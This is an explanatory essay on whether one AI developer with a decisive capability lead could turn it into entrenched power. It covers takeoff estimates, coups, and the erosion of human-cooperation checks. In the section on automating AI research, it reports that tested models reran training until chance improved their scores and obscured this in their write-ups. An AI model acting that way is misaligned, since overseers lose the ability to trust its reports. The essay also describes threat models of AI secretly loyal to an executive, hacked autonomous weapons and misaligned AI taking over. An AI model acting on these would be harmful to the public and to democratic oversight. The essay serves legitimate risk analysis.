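# Concentration of power when one AI developer gains a decisive lead

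## The claim and the ideas it rests on

People inside and outside the AI industry see concentration of power as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. They worry that a single company could build AI far better than anyone else's, and that the people in charge of it could then gain power that no court, rival or government could limit. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, considers this one of two things that could derail progress in AI, along with losing control of what AI systems aim at.

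People who worry about this often make the stronger claim that an organisation with such a lead would tend to use it to dominate competitors, extract wealth and stop rivals from catching up. If that is right, restraints should be built before any company gets so far ahead.

### A model nobody else has

Suppose a company trains a model that is far better than anything its competitors have, and has not yet released it. The company's leaders can sell access to anyone who pays, sell a weaker version and keep the strong one, or offer the model only to their government. They can also sell nothing, use the model to help build its successor, and decide again some months later with a larger lead. That last choice is an example of internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model, whether or not it has released the model.

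Parts of this have already happened. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both are debating whether to reserve future models for internal deployment. They cite safety, since many employees doubt that anyone can release the models safely. But a company that keeps a model back for good reasons is still its only user, which gives it an advantage over competitors. In a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that before its general release the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage", and that the team had moved some plans forward by about six months.

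The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to have a growing incentive to keep their best models internal. Patel argues that a public release requires safeguards, interfaces, lawyers and extra training in things like slide design that don't help AI research, and that each release might provoke a public or government backlash. The income from today's models is also small compared with what a company expects to earn by reaching much stronger AI first. Patel is advocating a law against this practice and presents the incentives starkly. Companies also have reasons to release their best models, since they need money to pay for chips and would lose customers to competitors if they withheld them, as long as they have serious competitors.

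When the AI forecaster Cotra (2026) wrote *Could a company overpower nations?* in June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other in AI development for about two years. Cotra worries that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Police and armed forces might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI, or the company might keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

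The end point need not look like a seizure of power. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an invented company called Apex AI that makes the breakthrough in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one secret council. Apex uses its early lead to win three of the nine seats, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger a few years later, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its partner could take over the council openly, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. The story is an illustration and isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it shows why a definition of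 the danger has to cover more than armed takeovers.

### Power and the things that limit it

Power is the ability to secure the outcomes one wants, even against resistance. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* takes this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that a person within a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Weber's definition makes power a matter of degree. It also requires other people, so a company that has a brilliant model but no dealings with anyone else does not yet have power.

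A post from the research group EuroSafeAI, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, distinguishes the power to produce an effect from power over someone who would rather not comply. A model that designs a useful drug gives its owner the first kind. The owner gains the second kind when it can make a health service accept terms that the service would refuse if it had an alternative. In economic life, a firm can gain the first kind without the second, since it may grow rich while making its customers richer, but in war and politics the two mostly coincide.

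Concentration of power is the degree to which few people hold it. Power is unequally distributed today, but it could be much more concentrated. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours. But no country earns much more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%.

Many checks help keep things that way. A check is any person, rule or institution that can block, delay, expose or reverse what a power-holder does. "Checks and balances" describes an arrangement in which several power-holders can check one another, as courts, legislatures and voters can in a democracy. Company law gives boards of directors a similar job.

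Power is also checked, though nobody designed it that way, by the need for people's cooperation. Large undertakings have always needed many people, any of whom can quit, stall or talk to a journalist. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Soldiers can refuse to fire. AI that does the work of employees and soldiers removes this check even if no law is repealed. This is a large part of why 80,000 Hours and EuroSafeAI think that institutions built around human labour may fail without it.

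Frontier developers train models at or near the most capable level in existence. They are trying to build superintelligence, or say they may soon have to control it. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes economic, scientific and military ability in its definition. According to Mills, the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were not superintelligent as of November 2026, although an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

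### What counts as extreme

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched in an order that sustains itself and "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". It could become entrenched because, for instance, a ruler no longer needs generals and officials who might turn on him, or because a lead in AI keeps renewing itself.

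This definition sets a high bar. Even a near-monopoly on a vital good fails the second part and probably the third. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and few firms have had a tighter hold on something so many others need. It could do harm by raising its prices or turning customers away, but it has not deprived most people of their livelihoods or their say in government, and Taiwan's legislature can still pass laws that bind it.

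The Khmer Rouge fall outside the definition for other reasons. They ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, murdered a quarter of its people and disempowered almost everyone in the country. But they did this without AI, to a small fraction of the world's population, and only until the Vietnamese army drove them from the capital. The definition evidently depends on how far a regime's power reaches and how long it lasts, so cruelty has to be judged separately.

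Other writers define concentration of power much more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts on which AI risks matter most, included any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unequal benefits. One of its examples was three large AI companies selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Somebody could reasonably think this is already happening. So an expert's concern about "power centralization" in that study is weak evidence that the expert expects anything Stead and Hobbs would call extreme.

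A great deal of harm falls between the two definitions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which deals with human rights in the European Union, places the worst of it where people cannot understand a decision that affects them, negotiate, change providers or obtain a review. A developer could do great harm by putting millions of customers and workers in that position, but it would not be the only power left if it still answered to a parliament.

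The strict definition is also awkward to use, because nobody can confirm that an arrangement is irreversible while there is still time to reverse it. Anyone who wants to prevent such an arrangement has to act on earlier signs, and needs an argument connecting those signs to the irreversible outcome.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. One frontier developer could gain a decisive lead, meaning a gap in AI capability large enough, if used, to let its holder prevail over all others combined.
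2. The people in control of that developer could turn the lead into power over others.
3. An organisation holding such power would tend to seek more, through market dominance, extraction of wealth and stopping rivals.
4. The checks that exist today would not hold it.
5. So checks must be in place before the lead exists.

The last line is the conclusion, and it rests on the often unstated assumption that an organisation no check can constrain will accept new checks only if it wants to. Someone who trusts a particular company's leaders to accept limits on their own power after they have won can agree with the first four lines and still reject the fifth.

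The conclusion does not follow from the first premise alone, though people who are alarmed by AI sometimes argue as if a big enough lead were sufficient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration by itself does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correction fail. The first explanation has to come from premises 2 and 3, and the second from premise 4.

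The argument also needs several premises to hold together, which is less likely than it feels when each one is plausible. A reader who gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance, supposing the ones before it hold, should give all four together only about 41%. That may still be high enough to act on, since a 41% chance of something irreversible would justify extensive precautions, and even a 5% chance would justify modest ones.

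People disagree about the downsides of precautions against concentrated power. 80,000 Hours, which ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, concedes that concentrated control could reduce other dangers. A developer without competitors has less reason to skimp on safety, and if only one actor has a model that can help design a bioweapon, fewer people can misuse it. Cotra sees the same conflict in any attempt to keep several companies evenly matched, because a tight race leaves each of them less time for safety work.

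### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

Much of the literature on AI risk is about a different danger, in which the AI itself ends up in charge. Tom Davidson, who researches how small groups might use AI to take over countries, compared the two dangers when introducing the report *AI-enabled coups*. In the first scenario, humanity develops superhuman AI that is misaligned (it has goals its makers did not intend), and the AI seeks and seizes power for itself. In the second, a small group controls the superhuman AI, and it seizes power for the group. Both scenarios may involve the same hacking, persuasion and weapons.

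Bensinger and colleagues think we are heading toward the first story. They expect superintelligence to pursue the wrong goals and, if developers build it with anything like present methods, to cause human extinction. On that view, it hardly matters which company is ahead, because no company will control the superintelligence it builds.

The argument about developers assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI obeys its controllers. This assumption is generous to the developers, since Mills's sources describe unreleased models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. It isolates a problem that better alignment would not solve and might make worse, because someone trying to seize power would want an AI that reliably does as it is told. Doubts about obedience could even protect the public a little, because, as 80,000 Hours suggests, people may hesitate to attempt a takeover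 with a tool that might turn on them.

In practice the two dangers overlap. One commenter on Davidson's post observed that the leader of a coup could not easily use human staff to supervise the AI, because most humans would oppose the plan. The leader would have to trust the AI, which would give a misaligned system a chance to take power. The AI might keep the new ruler for a while as a convenient figurehead who sincerely believed they were in charge. Calling that a takeover by a person or by an AI is a matter of wording. The phrase "its controllers" is also ambiguous, even when the AI works perfectly, because a model that obeys the chief executive will behave very differently from one that obeys the law when the two conflict.

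### What "tend to" commits anyone to

"Tend to" in premise 3 means that pressures would push most organisations holding such a lead to use it to get further ahead at others' expense, though some might not, so a single company's behaviour could neither prove nor refute the premise. The tendency could also be strong even if the extreme outcome is unlikely. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers. Routes that involve only a company leader make up about 8 percentage points of that, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. These are largely gut estimates, and someone could accept the 8% while being nearly certain that a company with a decisive lead would squeeze its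 customers and obstruct its rivals. Evidence against the tendency would be a record of organisations that had a large and secure advantage and could have pressed it, but mostly did not. For example, a leading developer might have kept selling its best model to competitors on fair terms, or supported binding limits on itself when it could have blocked them. If the developer held back because a regulator or a rival could have punished it, that would be evidence against premise 4, that existing checks would fail, but it would not show what the developer would do once nobody could punish it.

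## What makes a lead in AI decisive

Some frontier developer is always slightly ahead of the others, but few people, if any, think the current leader could take over the world. Premise 1 is that one developer could get much further ahead. Whether that lead would be decisive depends on how strictly the term is defined. How likely such a lead is depends mostly on how fast AI improves once it does most of the work of improving itself.

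### Decisive against whom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and would control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton could end arms races, and Bostrom thought that humanity would probably form one eventually. But a bad singleton would have no neighbours to draw away its people or overtake it, as can happen to a badly run country today.

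The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means technological and other advantages great enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination". An actor could hold this advantage without using it to form a singleton, as the United States arguably did while it alone had nuclear weapons, and countries could form a singleton by treaty without any of them holding the advantage. The 2005 paper describes how the advantage could lead to a singleton if an agency with a decisive lead in AI used its superiority "to prevent other agencies from catching up".

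Most leads in business fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage. A developer with a market lead has more customers than its competitors, perhaps only because it charges less. A monopolist is the only seller of something, but a court can still break it up because the monopolist has no force to match the state's police. Military superiority comes closer. The United States spends more on its armed forces than any other country, but it still can't disarm Russia without risking the destruction of its own cities. A decisive strategic advantage would have to include some way to prevent nuclear retaliation, such as a means of disabling the missiles before anyone could launch them.

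Whether a lead is decisive also depends on what everyone else can do, so no particular number of months or benchmark points makes it decisive. A model that could break into every important unpatched computer network might be decisive if nobody had fixed the flaws it exploits, but only useful if the runner-up's model had found and fixed them a month earlier.

### How three months becomes a large gap

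Cotra argues that the same lead in time can mean a small or a huge gap in capability, depending on how fast AI is improving. A follower that does everything the leader did, but three months later, stays three months behind, and the gap in capability is whatever the leader gained in those three months. Cotra sees a good chance that this gap will be huge if a company is a few months ahead around the time of "AI research parity", roughly the point at which AI does AI research as well as people do.

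METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

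If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, a developer with a lead of $t$ months has a horizon $2^{t/d}$ times as long as its follower's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lead gives a factor of $2^{3/3.6}$, or about 1.8. The leader's model would handle 27-hour tasks when the follower's handled 15-hour ones, which would win the leader many customers but would not be enough to win a war. If progress ran ten times faster, the horizon would double every 11 days, and once the leader had spent three months at that pace, the factor would be $2^{30/3.6}$, or about 320. If the follower's model could do 27-hour tasks, the leader's could do tasks that take a person more than four working years.

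| Pace of progress | Doubling time | A three-month lead is worth, at the November 2026 pace | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3 months | 1.8 |
| Twice as fast | 1.8 months | 6 months | 3.2 |
| Three times as fast | 1.2 months | 9 months | 5.7 |
| Ten times as fast | 11 days | 30 months | 320 |

The 320 is a ratio of task lengths, and nobody knows how to convert task length into the ability to overpower a country. A given multiple also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that the difficulty of tasks for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the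 relationship between task length and difficulty was close to regular, so the unevenness affects comparisons with the past more than comparisons between today's models.

Small errors in the doubling time also matter more when progress is faster. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR treats its human timings, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error of that size matters little at the current pace, where it changes the factor from 1.8 to between 1.7 and 1.9, but at ten times the pace it puts the factor anywhere from about 190 to about 610.

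A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. A constant gap would not affect the lead-time calculation, which uses only growth rates, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the doubling time for real work is 7.2 months instead of 3.6, the factor at ten times the pace falls from 320 to 18.

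### When AI research speeds itself up

The tenfold speed-up is a supposition, but it is worth taking seriously because AI improving AI could cause rapid growth in AI capability, known as an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) bases its argument on total research effort, human and AI combined. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The cognitive work that AI systems can do has been growing more than 500 times faster, because developers use more chips each year and get more out of each chip. This has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research. Once AI's contribution rivals that of people, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

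More research effort doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, though, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of research input more than doubles software efficiency.

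Let $r$ be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of that total takes twice as much work as the previous one, but the AI workforce has grown by a factor of $2^r$. If $r$ is 1, these effects cancel out and efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. If $r$ is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the amount of work required, so each doubling of software efficiency takes only $2^{(1-r)/r}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

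| $r$ | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years |
| 1 | the same time | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |

A modest change in $r$, from 0.7 to 1.2, shortens the wait from 27 years to three. This is a large part of why informed people disagree so much, given the same evidence, about whether a few months' lead matters. The model is also very simple. It leaves out new chips, which would shorten the wait, and it treats extra researchers as useful even when they have no spare computers for experiments.

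The best direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI development comes from inside Anthropic. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal performance data, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

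Tom Davidson, the researcher on AI-enabled coups, used these findings to examine each stage of the feedback loop, in which better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks the link from better models to more labour is much stronger than he used to. A shortage of computing power for experiments would weaken the link from labour to total effort. Some economists have argued that such a shortage would make extra labour nearly useless. Davidson thinks the doubling of pace at Anthropic rules this out, since labour accelerated there and compute growth didn't, though a shortage could still limit progress later. He has become only slightly more optimistic about how much extra effort improves models.

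Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will fully automate AI research quite soon. Whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence is a separate question, though people often conflate the two, and Davidson says the evidence on it "still could go either way". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws a starker conclusion from the same assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away.

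Davidson expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating after that. If that speedup is applied to the pace of November 2026, a developer with a three-month lead would have AI that can complete tasks 3 to 6 times as long as its rivals' AI can. This is a substantial commercial advantage, but it's hard to see how it would let the developer defeat all others combined. For a lead of only a few months to be decisive, it seems that either $r$ would have to be comfortably above 1 or the one-off jump in speed would have to be much larger than Davidson expects.

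### Where the leading developers stand

No developer had a decisive lead at the end of 2026, as far as anyone outside the companies could tell. When Cotra wrote in June, a few months separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which is a small gap at the present pace of progress. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months further behind. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two and four other models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

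These comparisons use models the public can buy. If a company holds back its best model, its lead could be larger than it appears. The share of a company's research that AI does may therefore give an earlier warning of a decisive lead than any public ranking.

Anthropic has begun to publish such a figure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that developers track how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic measured the first of these. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and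 a separate Claude evaluator graded how automated it was. By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

The large rise may exaggerate how much the need for people changed, since a task that moves just over the line from "collaborates" to "leads" counts in full. Claude also did the grading, so any bias in how it judges its own role would affect every number. The share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly, and each step had to wait for the previous one, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from faster work on the tasks that people still lead.

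Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new idea and make it work, which is closer to what the feedback loop requires. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. This fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for how much Sol's version slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

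Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups obscured this. Researchers therefore had to check everything, which reduces the time that automation saves. Two newer models didn't fully match the human paper's results, even though they probably had the paper in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

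This result is compatible with the doubling of pace at Anthropic, because AI can save researchers a great deal of time on code and experiments without inventing anything. Epoch AI has also found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is mostly in programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answer automatically. A computer can't check the choice of which research idea to pursue in the same way, and if AI stays weak at making that choice, human researchers will limit how fast the loop can run. But the test covered only one technique, and both of the models that attempted it without knowing the answer had successors by the time Epoch published.

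### Stolen, cut off or matched

If a foreign intelligence service copies the file containing a company's model, and that model is far ahead of the rest, the thief immediately has an equally capable model. But it needs chips to run the model, and with a tenth as many as the company, it can run only a tenth as many copies at the same speed. It may also lack the staff and methods to produce the next model, in which case the company starts to pull ahead again the next day. At the November 2026 pace of progress, that new lead would take months to matter. At ten times that pace, a week would bring more than two months' worth of progress. A single theft therefore doesn't necessarily end a decisive lead, although weekly thefts would. An undetected theft is perhaps more dangerous, since the company might start a confrontation believing it still had an advantage it had already lost.

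A company with a secure model may still depend on another firm for all its chips. That supplier can stop selling to it, by choice or under government order. This would limit how fast the company grows, but the chips it already has would keep working for years. If software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, cutting off deliveries might come too late to stop one. A company that rents its computers is far more exposed, because their owner can switch them off within hours. However good its model is, such a company does not have a decisive strategic advantage alone. It and the owner might have one together, if they kept cooperating and no government could interfere with the data centres.

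Two developers that are exactly level can't both have a decisive strategic advantage, since neither could prevail over a coalition that includes the other. Several teams do finish together in some simulation games. The public would not necessarily be safe, because two companies far ahead of everyone else could agree to cooperate and might then have a decisive advantage jointly. A tie is also hard to recognise, because benchmarks can't reliably separate two models that are a week apart. Yet at ten times the November 2026 pace, a week's lead would give the leader's model a time horizon about 1.6 times as long as the other's, nearly the same advantage as a three-month lead gave before.

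### Would rivals catch up first?

Leads in technology usually erode. Researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and competitors learn from the products they can buy. AI developers can also train a model on a better model's answers. Knowing that something is possible saves a follower many failed experiments. On this view, the leading AI developers stayed within months of one another for reasons that will continue to apply, so a large gap would close before anyone could exploit it.

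Whether a lead is decisive depends largely on what the leader chooses to reveal. If a company keeps a model to itself, nobody else can buy access to it or train on its answers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, the company said, the confidential details could speed up other developers' work. This caution would make little sense if competitors would soon learn everything anyway. Owen and Bye's experiment offers some evidence that even a published idea can take skill to use. Fable 5.1 apparently knew the human technique from its training but gave up on reproducing it after several failed experiments. Employees who leave take the skill to use such ideas with them, though, and a company can't prevent this as easily as it can delay a product.

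A follower could also make up for worse software with more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power in the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year and training efficiency about 3 times a year. They also cite an informal Anthropic estimate that improvements made after the main training run contribute a further 3 times. On those 2025 figures, software improves about ninefold a year, so a three-month software lead is worth about 1.7 times as much computing power, which a competitor could plausibly buy. If software improved ten times faster, the same lead would be worth more than 200 times as much computing power, and no competitor could buy that in three months. Extra chips can therefore offset a software lead well at ordinary speeds but poorly in an explosion, unless a shortage of computing power prevents the explosion, which Davidson regards as still plausible.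 He also suggests that many better algorithms may only work, or only become discoverable, at larger scales of computing, which would slow down any company that tried to improve software on a fixed stock of chips.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in the 2019 post *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* that power could become concentrated even if AI progress were gradual, contrary to what some people infer from all this. In the industrial era, he argued, a country thirty years ahead in technology could probably have defeated its rivals. Even a "slow" transition to advanced AI would be fast by historical standards. If technology advanced ten to a hundred times as quickly as it did in the industrial era, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead would be between about four months and three years. Leads of that size between companies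 or countries are quite ordinary, and the leader could try to extend its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while continuing to learn from everyone else's.

Kokotajlo seems right that a decisive lead doesn't require one sudden leap. The comparison with industrial powers is weaker in another respect, because a thirty-year lead among them would have covered everything at once, including steel, ships, guns and the people who knew how to use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science far more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A developer might therefore be the equivalent of thirty years ahead in software but only slightly ahead in anything it could use against a missile.

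The same unevenness would slow anyone trying to respond. People would not think or negotiate any faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many institutions work to fixed schedules. In their thought experiment, where twentieth-century history happens ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A lead that would disappear within six months could still be decisive if the governments that might resist it needed nine months to agree on what to do.

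## How a lead in AI becomes power over others

Premise 2 is that the people who control the leading AI company could turn its lead into power over others. A company could be years ahead in AI and still be unable to make police officers obey it, so these people would have to win over the many who could refuse to cooperate, or find a way to manage without them.

### The people a ruler needs

A dictator needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and a chief executive needs staff. Any of them can refuse, but one refusal rarely achieves much, so what each person does depends on what they expect the others to do. The EuroSafeAI post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* explains that political scientists model coups as coordination games for this reason. An officer who thinks the coup will fail stays out of it, and if most officers think so, it fails. Established democracies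 rarely have coups, partly because soldiers expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution. A plotter with an army of obedient machines would not have to convince anyone that the coup would succeed.

One person's refusal can sometimes be enough to prevent a disaster. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer warning of incoming American missiles, judged it to be false, and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the world needed human control over nuclear weapons to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI in charge of weapons could allow this kind of disobedience. Engineers could presumably build a system that refuses some orders, but the people with the most say over which orders it refuses may be the ones whose orders it should refuse.

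Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. A ministry or company that kept using human staff would fall behind others, and a government that relied on AI revenue would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. The power workers lost wouldn't necessarily go to an AI developer. It might go to chipmakers, businesses that use AI, or millions of shareholders. For a few people to gain power over everyone else, they would have to control the AI that replaced the workers.

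In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar calculate that by 2030 one company might be able to run between one and ten billion AI workers, if each needed only as much computation as a human brain. Replacing soldiers and factory workers would also require robots. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots that can match people at all physical tasks are still some way off.

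A ruler who had automated 95% of an army would still depend on the other 5% if the machines needed them for fuel and repairs. Those soldiers might even gain leverage, because no one else could stop the army. But a ruler can select, watch and pay a few thousand people much more easily than a few hundred thousand. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also point out that a plotter doesn't need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. The need for human cooperation could therefore stop protecting the public well before AI can do every job.

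### Loyalty and access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup easier: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

An army that obeys one person regardless of the law could come about without anyone quite approving it, even though the report expects a lot of pressure for AI to follow the law. In one of the report's examples, a military buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to follow orders. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so they carry out some illegal orders. The problem is hard to avoid even with more time, because in a constitutional crisis a court and a president may disagree about what the law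 is, and the robots would still have to do something.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group while appearing to work for the company or government that uses it. According to the report, the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading developer. In 2025 it would have been very difficult to secretly give a prominent model such a loyalty, because it would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might talk. If AI replaced those people, there might be nobody left to notice. A disloyal model used inside the company could also help build later models that shared its loyalty, including ones the company sold to an army. An army that inspected only the product it was buying might then be too late. Detection methods will improve, so an attempt might fail. But if one company has a large lead, inspectors will be using weaker AI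 to check the work of stronger AI.

Exclusive access could begin with a company withholding a model from the public for safety. The company might then keep the model from most of its own staff too. Meanwhile, its chief executive might demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, perhaps citing productivity. Once AI does the research, the company also needs fewer researchers with access. A handful of people could end up with far more powerful AI than anyone outside knew existed.

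A lead in AI matters most for gaining power through exclusive access to advanced AI. A president already commands an army and only needs soldiers who won't refuse orders, so the president could buy loyal AI from a company that was no better than its competitors. A chief executive has no army, so AI that obeys them gives them more control over the company, but they can control others only if the state relies on that AI or if they have abilities the state can't match.

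### Taking power by force

A chief executive who wanted to take over a country by force could try to capture the state's weapons or build new ones. They could try to capture weapons by hacking them or by using military AI that was secretly loyal to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that hacking has an advantage over bombing because a successful attacker can take control of a weapon as well as disable it.

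Hacking would work only if the military already relied on autonomous weapons. The attacker would have to break into many of them almost at once, before anyone could disconnect the rest, and use the captured ones to hold off the remaining human forces. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that this sounds implausible, but reply that the weapons might share the same software flaws if one developer's AI had designed most of them in a hurry. An army that bought from several independent developers would be much harder to capture. When their report came out in 2025, no army had enough autonomous weapons for such an attack to succeed.

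Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in its model Mythos. So a private company already had a capability that once belonged to states, apparently without setting out to get it. Anthropic responded in April by announcing Project Glasswing, an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. But ruling a country takes much more than hacking ability. An attacker could read a government's email or black out a city, but the police would still take orders from the government the next day.

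The remaining option is to build a private army. At present this takes thousands of people and several years, and others would notice. In one of the report's scenarios, a company has replaced all its staff with AI and owns a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make weapons. The government's best chance to prevent this would be while the factories were being built, since they need land, electricity and raw materials and are hard to hide. But it might have no legal grounds to act then, because the factories would be making ordinary goods.

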